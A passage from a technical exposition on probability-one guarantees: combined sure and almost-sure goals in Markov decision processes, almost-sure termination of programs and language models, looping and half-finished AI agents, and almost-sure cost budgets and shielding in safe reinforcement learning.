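This policy needs infinite memory because it has to keep track of the round, and there is no last round. No policy with finite memory can replace it. Suppose a policy had only $M$ memory states. If it ever went through more than $M$ failures in a row without calling the engineer, some memory state would repeat, and the policy could then follow the same loop forever. If the attempts kept failing, there would be no more backups. To avoid this, the policy has to call the engineer after at most $M$ failures in a row. But then every round has a chance of at least $2^{-M}$ of ending in a call, so over infinitely many rounds the server almost surely calls infinitely often.

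This matters less in practice than it sounds. The policy only has to store the round number and the number of attempts in that round. At one round per second, a 32-bit counter would last more than a century. A finite-memory policy that always calls after 20 failures violates the second goal with probability one, but a server that makes one backup a day would call the engineer about once in 2,900 years. "Only finitely many calls" is a liveness property, so nobody could ever observe a violation.

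Berthon and colleagues also give a method for deciding whether a suitable policy exists, and extend it to cases where the second goal must hold with some stated probability below one. Infinite memory can be necessary there too, but finite memory is enough if the second goal is just to reach some target.

### Where only limit-sure is possible

The server can achieve its second goal with probability one because that goal allows any finite number of calls. Suppose instead that the server needs only one backup. It must surely complete the backup, and its second goal is to do so without the engineer. This problem has the same structure as Chatterjee and Piterman's example, in which a player repeats a gamble but must surely stop.

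As in that example, the server can achieve the second goal limit-surely but not almost surely. If it calls the engineer after $N$ failures, it avoids the call with probability $1-2^{-N}$, which is below 1 because $N$ must be finite.

For a single parity goal in a finite MDP, limit-sure and almost-sure guarantees coincide because there is always a best policy that uses neither memory nor randomness. A finite MDP has only finitely many such policies, so if policies can get arbitrarily close to probability one, the best of these must reach it. The backup example has two such policies, always trying the automatic backup and always calling the engineer. The first avoids the engineer with probability one.

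The sure requirement excludes that policy, because one of its runs never completes the backup. Policies that count their attempts satisfy the requirement, but none of them is best, since waiting for one more failure is always better. As $N$ grows, they approach the policy of never calling, which the requirement excludes. For safety on its own, the limit of such a sequence of policies is itself safe, so the limit-sure and almost-sure grades coincide. But when something must surely happen eventually, the limit can violate that requirement even if every policy in the sequence satisfies it.

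Chatterjee and Piterman also checked the other combinations of the three grades for two parity goals. Only the combinations of a sure goal with an almost-sure or limit-sure one are new problems. Requiring two goals to hold surely is the same as requiring a single sure goal, that both hold. If neither goal has to hold surely, the problem reduces to whether both can hold together almost surely. They also worked out how to decide whether a finite-memory policy is enough, because such policies correspond to machines that one can build. For an MDP, they convert this question into a game with no randomness. If a finite-memory policy exists, there is one with at most roughly as many memory states as the sure goal has priorities.

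### Adding an opponent

Some systems face both chance and an opponent, such as a network that loses packets at random and has an attacker on it. A policy must then achieve its goals whatever the opponent does. Before 2026, the known method for combined sure and almost-sure parity goals in such games was to check each of the opponent's exponentially many memoryless policies. This determined whether a winning policy existed but did not show how to play. Doyen and Guha found a recursive algorithm that also constructs the policy.

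Their construction generalises the server's rounds. The player starts with a policy that achieves both goals almost surely and limits the length of any streak of bad luck for the sure goal. If a streak reaches the limit, the player switches to a second policy, which protects the sure goal on every run but may damage the other goal. Once the danger is over, the player returns to the first policy with a higher limit. Doyen and Guha choose the limits so that the chance of a switch in round $i$ is below $2^{-i}$. The player then almost surely stops switching, and from there on the first policy achieves the other goal with probability one.

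They also worked out how much memory the player needs for different goals. If the sure goal is to eventually stop visiting certain states, the player needs no memory. If the almost-sure goal is to visit certain states infinitely often, finite memory is enough. The server has a sure goal of doing something infinitely often and an almost-sure goal of eventually stopping something else. This combination can require infinite memory, even without an opponent.

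Whether a winning policy exists depends only on which transitions are possible, as in the simpler search for probability-one states. But a policy that works for one set of probabilities may fail for another. Suppose an automatic backup succeeds with probability $p$ instead of one half. If the server makes up to $i$ attempts in round $i$, the expected number of calls is

$$(1-p)+(1-p)^2+(1-p)^3+\dots=\frac{1-p}{p},$$

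which is finite for every positive $p$. At $p=0.1$ it is 9. So this policy works even if the designer has no idea what $p$ is. A less patient server might make only about $2\log_2 i$ attempts in round $i$. At $p=0.5$ the chance of a call in round $i$ is then about $1/i^2$, and these chances have a finite sum. At $p=0.1$ the chance is about $1/i^{0.3}$, the sum is infinite, and the server almost surely calls the engineer infinitely often.

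### Averages over a limited window

Parity conditions don't measure how well a system performs. A common measure of performance is the long-run average of the payoff the system receives at each step. A system can have a good long-run average despite terrible stretches of any length, if they become rare enough. The stricter *window mean payoff* condition requires that, starting from any step after some point in the run, the average payoff reaches a stated threshold within a limited number of steps.

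In *Sure-Almost-Sure and Sure-Limit-Sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, Gaba and Guha study policies that must achieve one threshold surely and a higher one almost surely or limit-surely. In their first example, an agent can stay where it is and receive a reward of 1 per step, or it can gamble. If it gambles, it receives −1 at the first step. At the second step, it is equally likely to receive −1 and return to where it started, or to receive 1 and move to a state where the reward is 5 per step forever. The window is two steps long, and the policy must achieve a threshold of 1 surely and a threshold of 5 with as high a probability as possible.

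The agent can gamble up to $N$ times and then stay put. This guarantees at least 1 per step in the long run, and the agent gets 5 with probability $1-2^{-N}$. To get 5 with probability one, it would have to gamble again after any number of losses. On the run where it always loses, it would gamble infinitely often, and each gamble would produce a two-step window with an average of $-1$. So it can achieve the higher threshold limit-surely but not almost surely.

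An ordinary long-run average would give a different result. The agent could gamble at increasingly long intervals, at around steps 4, 8, 16 and so on. It would still gamble as many times as necessary, so it would almost surely end up with 5 per step. If it lost every time, each loss would leave it 4 worse off than staying put, but after a million steps it would have lost only 18 times, lowering its average by less than 0.0001. In the limit its average would still be 1, so this policy achieves the lower threshold surely and the higher one almost surely. It needs infinite memory because the gaps keep growing. In the extended version of the paper, Gaba and Guha (2026) give the general reason for the difference. For parity and long-run averages, a policy may have to alternate forever between protecting the sure goal and pursuing the almost-sure one. With a window, it has only a limited number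 of steps in which to satisfy both.

This restriction also helps in building the system, because whenever a policy can achieve one window threshold surely and another almost surely, some policy with finite memory can too. For $n$ states and a window of $\ell$ steps, $3n\ell$ memory states are enough. With 100 states and a window of 10 steps, that is 3,000 memory states, which can be encoded in 12 bits.

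Achieving both goals can still take more memory than achieving either alone. In another of their examples, the window's length isn't fixed in advance but must be bounded on each run. Each attempt to reach a high-payoff state subtracts 30 from the agent's total payoff, and each step of waiting adds 1. The agent has to keep its average from falling below 0 on every run and almost surely reach an average of 5. Either goal alone requires no memory. To achieve both, the agent has to wait at least 30 steps before each attempt, and it needs 31 memory states to count them.

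If only a limit-sure guarantee is possible, the agent pursues the higher threshold for $N$ steps and falls back on the lower one if it hasn't succeeded by then. Gaba and Guha show that $N$ grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted chance of missing the higher threshold. In the gambling example, 20 gambles are enough to reduce that chance to one in a million. But in the worst case $N$ also grows exponentially with the number of states. With ten states and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, it can be on the order of ten billion steps. A counter of that size takes only 34 bits, but at one step per second the agent could spend more than 300 years on the higher threshold before falling back.

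## Stopping with probability one: programs, language models and agents

Programmers want most programs to stop on every run. For some problems, though, every deterministic program fails, so the best anyone can write is a program that stops with probability one.

### Problems that need a coin

In the dining philosophers problem, five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. The philosophers stand for computers and the forks for resources they share. Suppose the philosophers start in the same state, follow the same deterministic rule with nobody in charge, and happen to act at the same moments. Their states will then always match. If one picks up the left fork, they all do, and nobody can get a right fork. No other deterministic rule would let anyone eat under these conditions, because all five would have to eat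 at once and there aren't enough forks.

Daniel Lehmann and Michael Rabin published a randomized solution in 1981. Each hungry philosopher tosses a coin to decide which fork to pick up first, waits for that fork, and then checks the other one. If a neighbour has it, the philosopher puts the first fork down and tosses again. When all five act in step, a round passes without anyone eating only if all five coins agree, which has probability 1/16. The chance that nobody has eaten after $k$ rounds is therefore $16^{-k}$. Lehmann and Rabin proved that someone almost surely eats under any other timing too, as long as no philosopher stops acting altogether. It is still possible for the coins to agree in every round, in which case everybody starves.

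Consensus is a more practical example. Several computers have to agree on a value, 0 or 1, over a network that may delay messages for any length of time. In the early 1980s, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if even one computer might crash, essentially because the others can't tell a crashed computer from a slow one. In 1983, Michael Ben-Or avoided this limit with a protocol in which the computers vote in rounds, and a computer that sees no clear majority tosses a coin for its next vote. Two computers never decide on different values, so the safety part of the requirement holds on every run. Only the liveness part, that they reach a decision, depends on the coins eventually agreeing, which happens with probability one. This can take many rounds, since ten computers that all toss agree with probability only 1/512.

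### Three kinds of termination

*Almost-sure termination* means that a program stops with probability one, however long it takes. *Positive almost-sure termination* means that the expected number of steps is finite, which implies almost-sure termination. The strongest of the three is termination within a fixed bound, where every run stops after at most $N$ steps.

If each step of a program has only finitely many possible outcomes, and every run on a given input stops, then there is a bound on how long those runs can be. For such programs, there is no kind in between, where every run on an input stops but there is no bound. Suppose the runs could be arbitrarily long. Then some outcome of the first step would allow arbitrarily long continuations, as would some outcome of the step after it, and so on. Following those outcomes would give a run that never stops, which contradicts the assumption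 that every run stops.

A finite Markov chain that terminates almost surely also terminates positively almost surely, meaning that its expected running time is finite, because the chance that it is still running shrinks by a constant factor with every block of steps. A program with an unbounded variable can terminate almost surely and still have an infinite expected running time.

### The random walk

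Take again the walker who starts at 1 and moves up or down by one at each step, and let the walk stop at 0. Let $p$ be the chance of moving down and $h$ the chance of ever reaching 0. The walker either steps down at once or steps up to 2, and then has to come down by one twice, so

$$h=p+(1-p)\,h^2.$$

The solutions are $1$ and $p/(1-p)$. The probability of stopping is the smaller one, because the chance of stopping within $n$ steps starts at zero and rises with $n$ but never passes the smaller solution. The same reasoning for the mean number of steps $m$ gives $m=1+2(1-p)m$, so $m=1/(2p-1)$ if $p$ is above one half. For a fair walk, where $p=1/2$, the equation becomes $m=1+m$, which has no finite solution.

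| Chance of stepping down | Chance of ever stopping | Mean number of steps | Runs still going after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 1 | 50 | 0.02% |
| 0.50 | 1 | Infinite | 0.8% |
| 0.49 | 0.961 | Infinite | 3.9% |

The fair walk stops almost surely, but not positively almost surely, because its mean running time is infinite. Half of its runs stop at the first step, and the infinite mean comes from a few extremely long ones. The chance of still running after $n$ steps is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps. If a tester cuts every run off at 10,000 steps, the average length is about 160, and if the cut-off is a million steps, it is about 1,600.

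A finite mean helps an engineer choose a time limit. If the mean is 50 steps, at most 1% of runs can last more than 5,000 steps, since otherwise those runs alone would push the mean above 50. For the 0.51 walk, the true figure is about 0.1%. For the fair walk, a limit of about 6,400 steps cuts off 1% of runs, and reducing that to 0.1% requires a limit of about 640,000.

At 0.49, about 3.9% of runs never stop. The runs that do stop have exactly the same length distribution as runs of the 0.51 walk, with a mean of 50 steps, so an engineer who recorded only finished runs could not tell the two programs apart.

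### How to prove that a program stops

To prove that an ordinary program stops, a programmer can look for a *variant*, a whole number that falls at every step and can't go below zero. The natural counterpart for programs that use chance is a *ranking supermartingale*, a function $V$ that gives each state a nonnegative number and falls by at least some fixed $\varepsilon$ per step on average until the program stops. If $V$ starts at $V_0$, the expected number of steps is at most $V_0/\varepsilon$, because otherwise the average of $V$ would drop below zero. For the 0.51 walk, the walker's position works as $V$. It falls by 0.02 per step on average, so the mean is at most $1/0.02=50$ steps, which is also the exact mean.

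A ranking supermartingale proves that a program's mean running time is finite, so the fair walk, whose mean is infinite, can't have one. An older rule doesn't require a quantity to fall on average. It uses a whole-number variant that stays between a fixed floor and ceiling and has at least some fixed positive chance of falling at each step. If the floor and ceiling are 100 apart, the program must be able to stop within 100 steps from any state, which the fair walk can't do from 1,000.

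A rule that does cover the fair walk comes from McIver, Morgan and colleagues (2018), in *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination*. It needs a function $V$, again never negative, that meets three conditions:

- $V$ never rises on average.
- Whenever $V$ has a positive value $v$, it falls by at least $d(v)$ with probability at least $q(v)$. Both $d$ and $q$ are positive and never increase as $v$ grows.
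- The program stops when $V$ reaches 0.

For the fair walk, the position works once more, with $d=1$ and $q=1/2$.

To see why the rule is correct, we fix a height $H$. Since $V$ never rises on average, the chance that it ever reaches $H$ is at most $V_0/H$. While $V$ is below $H$, each step lowers it by at least $d(H)$ with probability at least $q(H)$, and about $H/d(H)$ such falls in a row bring it to 0. The probability of staying below $H$ forever without stopping is therefore zero, by the same argument as for a finite Markov chain. So the program stops with probability at least $1-V_0/H$. This holds for every $H$, so the program stops with probability one. For example, the fair walk reaches 0 before 1,000 with probability 99.9%. The condition that $d$ never increases with $v$ rules out a program that takes $V$ from 2 to 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, and never stops.

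McIver and colleagues knew from older mathematics that a suitable $V$ must exist for a fair walk on a two-dimensional grid, but they could not write one down. *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, 2024) gave the first complete rules for programs with discrete random choices, meaning that every such program that stops almost surely has a proof of this kind. The paper includes an explicit proof for the two-dimensional walk. It also shows that the 2018 rule is complete, although its authors had believed otherwise.

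The main idea is short if we leave out choices by a scheduler. We number the program's states. A run that stops visits only finitely many of them, so from any given state the chance of ever going beyond state number $n$ goes to zero as $n$ grows. We can therefore choose thresholds $n_1<n_2<\dots$ so that from each of the first $k$ states, the chance of going beyond $n_k$ is at most $2^{-k}$. Let $V(s)$ be the sum of these chances from $s$ over all the thresholds. Then $V$ is finite, never rises on average as the program runs, and grows without limit as the state number increases. This proves that $V$ exists but doesn't help much in finding it, because computing those chances is at least as hard as the original problem.

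Positive almost-sure termination is harder to prove when a scheduler makes some of the choices. Suppose a program has a counter that starts at 1. In each round, the scheduler can continue or leave. If it continues, the program stops with probability 1/2 and otherwise multiplies the counter by 4. If it leaves, the program counts down to 0 and then stops. A scheduler that leaves after $n$ rounds adds $2^{-n}\cdot4^n=2^n$ steps to the expected time. This is finite for every $n$ but grows without bound, so no finite starting value of a ranking supermartingale is large enough. *Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, 2023) makes this argument with a game in which Hercules cuts heads off a Hydra that keeps growing new ones. The paper's proof rule assigns states infinite ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity, instead of ordinary numbers.

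### Why no algorithm can decide these questions

Graph search settles almost-sure termination for a finite Markov chain. For programs with unbounded variables there is no general algorithm, even without a scheduler. Kaminski and Katoen (2015), in *On the Hardness of Almost–Sure Termination*, worked out exactly how hard the two problems are, by counting how often "for every" and "there is" have to alternate when one writes the question out:

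- An ordinary program halts if *there is* a $k$ such that it stops within $k$ steps.
- A program stops almost surely if *for every* $\delta>0$ *there is* a $k$ such that it stops within $k$ steps with probability at least $1-\delta$.
- Its expected time is finite if *there is* a $c$ such that *for every* $k$, the average length of runs cut off at $k$ steps is at most $c$.

Once all the numbers are fixed, a computer can check the remaining statement by going through every sequence of coin tosses up to step $k$. Logicians call "for every, there is" questions $\Pi_2$ and "there is, for every" questions $\Sigma_2$. Kaminski and Katoen proved that almost-sure termination is $\Pi_2$-complete and positive almost-sure termination is $\Sigma_2$-complete. Every question of either form therefore translates into the matching termination question, so no rewording could remove the "for every" or the "there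 is".

Whether an ordinary program $Q$ halts on every input $1,2,3,\dots$ is a standard $\Pi_2$-complete question, and it has a short translation into a question about stopping almost surely. A new program picks input $n$ with probability $2^{-n}$ and runs $Q$ on it. Every input has positive probability, so the new program stops almost surely exactly when $Q$ halts on all of them.

The case of a finite mean running time uses a program that runs $Q$ on input 1, then on input 2, and so on. Before each step of $Q$, the program tosses a coin and stops if it lands tails. Whenever $Q$ finishes an input, the program idles for $2^t$ steps, where $t$ is the number of tosses so far. It reaches this point with probability $2^{-t}$, so each finished input adds one step to the mean. The mean is therefore finite exactly when there is some input that $Q$ never finishes.

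Running a program for longer can't settle whether it stops almost surely. Checking every possible outcome of the fair walk's first 10,000 steps shows that it stops with probability at least 99.2%, and checking more steps would raise that bound. But the bound stays below 1 after any number of steps, so this method can't prove that the probability is exactly 1.

### When a language model ends its text

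A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including an *end token*. The software then picks a token, and the text stops if it picks the end token. Could the text go on forever?

The rule for accumulating risk applies here, with the end token counted as the failure. If the chance of the end token at step $t$ is $1/(t+1)$, the text stops with probability one. But its expected length is the sum of the probabilities that it is still going after 0, 1, 2 and more steps, which is $1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots$ and therefore infinite. This would be hard to detect from samples, since texts cut off at a million tokens would have an average length of about 14 tokens. If the chance is $1/(t+1)^2$ instead, the text never ends with probability $\frac12$.

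Some neural language models stop with probability one, and others can run forever. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) describes a tiny recurrent network, which carries a memory forward from token to token, whose end token has probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. In another of the paper's networks, that probability falls from 0.5 to 0.27, 0.12 and 0.05, and keeps falling exponentially. It never reaches zero, yet about 30% of the probability goes to endless text. A simpler way for a model to produce endless text is to enter a state that the end token can't follow. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, a set of lecture notes by Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), gives the example of a coin that comes up heads forever if the first toss is heads, which happens half the time.

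The language models in wide use are mostly transformers, and Du and colleagues proved that these stop with probability one. Their proof goes as follows:

1. The vocabulary is finite, so the vectors that represent the input tokens all lie within some bounded region.
2. Each layer of a transformer takes weighted averages of vectors and then applies continuous functions. An average of vectors from a bounded region stays within bounds no matter how many there are, so the layer's output is bounded too, regardless of the length of the text.
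3. The number of layers is fixed, so the final output also lies in a bounded region. (In a recurrent network the number of operations grows with the text, which is how the end token's chance can shrink to nothing.)
4. The last operation, called softmax, turns this output into probabilities that are always positive and depend on it continuously. Over a closed and bounded region, the end token's probability therefore has a positive minimum $\varepsilon$.

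The probability that the text is still going after $n$ steps is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero. The expected length is at most $1/\varepsilon$, so termination is also positive, meaning that the expected number of steps is finite.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because $\varepsilon$ can be extremely small. Suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and the end token's score going into softmax can be up to 40 points below every other token's. Its lowest possible probability is then about $4\times10^{-23}$. At a thousand tokens a second, generating a text as long as the corresponding bound on expected length would take far longer than the age of the universe. The proof also fails if some probabilities can be exactly zero. Du and colleagues exclude alternatives to softmax that allow zeros, but rounding can also produce them.

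### What truncated sampling does

Software often chooses the next token from only the most likely candidates. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most likely token, *top-k sampling* keeps only the $k$ most likely, and *nucleus sampling* keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. All three methods may discard the end token.

An example from Du and colleagues' paper shows that whether a language model stops can depend on the decoding method. The text starts with the letter *a*. After an *a*, the next token is *a* with probability 0.7, *b* with 0.2 and the end token with 0.1. After a *b*, it is *b* with 0.9 and the end token with 0.1. Full sampling has a 10% chance of stopping at every step, so it stops almost surely. Greedy decoding writes *a* forever. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.8 keeps *a* and *b* after an *a*, but only *b* after a *b*, so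 it never stops either. Top-2 sampling does stop almost surely, because it keeps the end token after a *b*.

In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved a general result about methods that always discard at least one of the lowest-ranked tokens. For any such method, some language model stops almost surely under full sampling but runs forever with probability one under that method. Their simplest remedy is never to discard the end token. This keeps its probability at least as high as under full sampling, so the text stops almost surely if that probability has a positive minimum.

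In their experiments with small recurrent networks, full sampling never went past 1,500 tokens, but greedy decoding passed that limit on about 12% of prompts with one kind of network and 1.5% with another. With GPT-2, an early transformer, greedy decoding passed 500 tokens on 38% of prompts. They also tried a version of GPT-2 in which the chance of continuing shrinks by at least 0.25% at every step. After about 280 tokens, the end token must have a probability above one half, so even greedy decoding must pick it, which puts a fixed bound on the length. None of the texts reached 500 tokens, but the modified network was noticeably worse at predicting text.

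GPT-2 is obsolete, but reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, have the same problem. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to several open models and counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At low *temperature*, which concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, every model looped on some responses. The rate was 76% for one model with 1.5 billion parameters and 37% for a version with 32 billion.

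They suggest that one cause of looping is a step that is hard to learn. Suppose that in the training data the correct next step has probability 0.7 and restating a known fact has probability 0.3. If the model can't distinguish the correct step from four wrong ones, it spreads the 0.7 over all five, so each gets 0.14. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable option, then restates the fact every time. Repetition makes this worse, because the more often a passage has appeared, the more probability the model assigns to repeating it. Higher temperatures removed most of the looping, but the smaller models still wrote much longer answers than the larger ones.

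### Agents that never stop

An AI agent repeatedly calls a language model, carries out the actions the model chooses, such as searching the web or changing a file, and feeds back the results. Even if every call stops, the loop around the calls may not. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that keep making costly calls with no effective limit, and confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects (0.7%). The search missed at least seven other cases, so the true share is higher. They found the loops by analysing code, so the figure includes loops that could run forever but may never have done so.

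The most common fault was a retry without a limit. In one project, the program requests a plan from a language model and retries if it can't read the answer. If each answer is readable with probability 0.9, independently of the others, this loop stops almost surely, after about 1.1 attempts on average. But that probability depends on the request. A document that makes the model produce unreadable answers every time would keep the loop going forever, and Hou and colleagues point out that an attacker could supply one.

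The usual remedy is a step limit, which the popular frameworks for building agents all offer. Developers sometimes leave it out, switch it off or put it where it doesn't cover the loop. A limit that does cover the loop guarantees that the agent stops, whatever the language model does. Like the sender who gives up after three attempts, though, the agent may stop before finishing the task.

An agent can reach its step limit without going in circles. *DetourBench* (2026) gave agents 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest solution needs. Of 99 failures, 95 used up all the steps, but only 7.6% of steps were repeated or invalid, so the agents were mostly still searching. Loops do occur, however. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of phone agents with a limit of 50 steps, one open model swiped the same way 38 times in a row.

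A higher limit helps only up to a point. In *EpiBench* (2026), which tests research tasks, raising the limit from 5 tool calls to 10 improved success across the models tested, but raising it to 15 made little further difference. Telling the agent about the limit can also help. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) describes a test using 217 questions that agents had tended to loop on. Without warnings, 14.7% of runs ended with no answer. When the software began warning the agent after it had used 65% of its steps, every run produced an answer, and accuracy rose from 35% to 44%.

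### Tasks left half done

Running out of steps does little harm when an agent only answers questions, but an agent that acts on the world may leave things worse than before it started. *Atomix* (2026) describes an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car, and then sends a confirmation email. If a step limit stops the agent after it reserves the hotel, the customer has a flight and a room but no car. An endless run would violate the liveness property that the agent eventually completes the booking, whereas stopping the run early can violate the safety property that the agent never leaves a booking half made.

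One remedy is to undo what the agent has done. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) lists ways this can fail, such as when an action cannot be undone, the undoing is never triggered, or it is incomplete. If a call to an outside service got no reply, it may be unclear whether there is anything to undo. *Atomix* goes further and lets actions become permanent only once that is safe for the whole group, since some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be reversed. Such measures are still rare in research on long-running agents. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) offer any way to roll back changes.

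Agents also stop too early. In *iOSWorld*, GPT-5.4 found the right fare but stopped after 8 of its 50 steps without pressing the button to request the ride. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) tested a check that lets an agent finish only if every part of its answer traces back to recorded evidence. On made-up data tasks, agents that began with incomplete evidence stopped without support for their answers in 40 of 66 runs under an existing controller and in none under the new check. Such a check can prevent an agent from ever finishing, so it also needs a step limit. Liu allowed four decisions per run, and 97 of all 132 runs, including those that started with complete evidence, reached a supported answer within that limit.

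## Safety constraints in reinforcement learning: on average, with high probability, or almost surely

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns its policy by trial and error. It receives a number called a reward after each step, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total. If crashing loses no reward, the agent will crash whenever that is quicker, so researchers often add a second number, a cost for unsafe behaviour, and constrain it. The most common constraint limits only the average cost across runs, so an agent can satisfy it even when a third of its runs exceed the limit.

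### The constrained MDP

A *constrained MDP* is an MDP with a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t\ge 0$ at each step $t$, and a constraint on the costs. The total cost of an episode, or one full run of the task, is $C=c_1+c_2+\dots$. The agent looks for the policy $\sigma$ that maximizes the expected total reward $E^\sigma[r_1+r_2+\dots]$ among the policies that satisfy the constraint.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven versions of the constraint. These are the main kinds, with a robot that sometimes bumps into things as the example:

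| Constraint | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $E^\sigma[C]\le d$ | The robot averages at most 5 bumps per episode |
| Chance constraint | $\Pr^\sigma(C\le d)\ge 1-\varepsilon$ | At least 99% of episodes have at most 5 bumps |
| Almost-sure budget | $\Pr^\sigma(C\le d)=1$ | An episode with more than 5 bumps has probability zero |
| Almost-sure limit at every step | $\Pr^\sigma(c_t\le \ell)=1$ for every $t$ | At every step, an impact above a set force has probability zero |

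The limit on expected total cost is popular because the cost has the same form as the reward, so an algorithm can weigh one against the other. In the *Lagrangian* method, the agent uses any standard training method to maximise its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is above the limit $d$ and lowers it while the average is below.

Chance constraints are harder to train on, because the probability that something happens during an episode is not a sum of per-step contributions. A common workaround is to apply the same limit to the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never smaller than the probability of at least one. Meeting this limit guarantees the chance constraint, but it can be too strict, because a policy that seldom enters a hazard may spend many steps there when it does.

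Requiring a limit to hold with probability one at each step is equivalent to requiring it to hold with probability one over the whole episode. A violation at any given step has probability zero, and the union of countably many events of probability zero also has probability zero. The two requirements are not equivalent for chance constraints, because small risks accumulate over the steps.

### A damage budget of five

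*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) compares an average limit with an almost-sure one on a very small problem. The agent can go left, which earns 1 unit of reward, does 1 unit of damage and leaves the agent where it was, or go right, which ends the episode. This is like an operator choosing whether to run a machine above its rated load for another hour or switch it off.

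Suppose the expected damage may be at most 5. One of the best policies under this constraint goes left with probability 5/6 at every step, which makes the average number of moves to the left exactly 5. The damage exceeds 5 whenever the agent goes left six times in a row, and this has probability

$$\left(\tfrac56\right)^6\approx 0.33.$$

The policy therefore does more than 5 units of damage in about 33% of episodes and more than 10 in 13%. In 17% it goes right immediately and does none.

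Now suppose that the damage must almost surely be at most 5. The best policy goes left five times and then right, so it never exceeds the budget. Both policies earn an average reward of 5, so the stronger guarantee doesn't reduce it here. With only the average limit, the agent has no reason to prefer the steadier policy.

The average limit also allows worse policies. An agent could toss a weighted coin before the episode, go left six times with probability 5/6, and otherwise go right at once. This policy also averages 5 units of damage and a reward of 5, but it exceeds the budget in 83% of episodes. No policy that meets the average limit can exceed the budget more often, because each episode over budget has at least 6 units of damage, and the average would then be above 5.

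### Keeping track of the remaining budget

A *stationary* policy chooses its action from the current state alone. Under a constraint on expected total cost, stationary policies can match the expected reward of any policy that uses the whole history, but they cannot always do so under an almost-sure budget. In the left-or-right problem, the agent stays in the same state until the episode ends, so a stationary policy is a fixed probability $q$ of going left. If $q$ is positive, the agent has a positive probability, $q^6$, of moving left six times in a row. The only stationary policy that almost surely stays within the budget therefore goes right at once and earns nothing.

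Castellano and colleagues solve this by adding one number to the state, the remaining budget

$$K_t=\Delta-(\text{damage so far}),$$

where $\Delta$ is the total budget. The agent can now go left while $K_t$ is at least 1 and go right when it reaches 0. They prove that the agent needs no other information about the past. For every policy that keeps to the budget almost surely, some policy that looks only at the state and $K_t$ also keeps to it and earns the same expected reward.

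Counting moves instead of damage would not be as good. Suppose each move to the left does damage with probability only 0.6. An agent that counts its moves has to stop after five, since all five might have done damage. An agent that watches $K_t$ can carry on until the fifth unit of damage, which takes 8.3 moves on average. (Its episodes then end almost surely but not surely, because on one possible run no move ever does damage.)

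The remaining budget also turns a condition on the whole episode into a limit on each step, which may do no more damage than the budget has left. Staying within the budget is a safety property, so in a finite MDP a policy that stays within it with probability one stays within it on every possible run.

### The smallest budget that is enough

In a larger problem, the agent has to know which actions it can afford. Let $k_*(s,a)$ be the smallest remaining budget with which the agent can take action $a$ in state $s$ and still be sure of staying within the budget, provided it acts well afterwards. Castellano and colleagues show that

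$$k_*(s,a)=\max_{s'\text{ possible}}\Big[D(s,a,s')+\min_{a'}k_*(s',a')\Big],$$

where $s'$ ranges over the states that might come next, and $D(s,a,s')$ is 1 if the move to $s'$ might do damage and 0 if it can't. The maximum means that the agent prepares for the worst possible next state, and the minimum means that it then takes the most economical action.

Suppose a delivery robot can reach its destination by a ramp or by a detour. The detour does no damage. On the ramp, the robot arrives undamaged with probability 0.99 and otherwise slides into gravel, which scratches it once. Getting out of the gravel scratches it again. To find the values of $k_*$, start with 0 for every action and apply the formula repeatedly:

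1. In the first round, getting out of the gravel rises to 1 because it does damage. The ramp also rises to 1 because of the slide.
2. In the second round, the ramp rises to 2, one scratch for the slide and one for getting out.
3. In the third round nothing changes, so the calculation is finished. The detour has stayed at 0.

A robot that is allowed only one more scratch must take the detour, even though the expected damage on the ramp is just 0.02. It would have to take the detour even if the chance of sliding were one in a billion. Starting from 0 matters because adding the same number to every value gives another solution of the equation, and the agent needs the smallest solution.

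As with the graph searches in model checking, the calculation uses only which transitions are possible. An agent that doesn't know them can try each action in each state many times and note the outcomes. If every possible outcome has probability at least $\mu$, then

$$\frac1\mu\,\ln\frac{2|S|^2|A|}{\delta}$$

tries of each action in each state are enough to see all of them with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. With 100 states, four actions, $\mu=0.01$ and $\delta=0.01$, that is about 1,600 tries. With $\mu$ at one in a million, it is about 16 million. An agent that stops earlier may never have seen the slide, and would then treat the ramp as free. What the agent gets from learning is therefore a guarantee of two grades: with probability at least $1-\delta$, it learns rules that keep it within the budget almost surely.

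### Shielding

A *shield* removes unsafe actions before the agent can choose them. The rule "never take an action whose $k_*$ is above the remaining budget" is a shield, and it is no stricter than necessary, since the policies that obey it are exactly those that keep to the budget. The agent can use any training algorithm to find the most rewarding policy that uses only the remaining actions.

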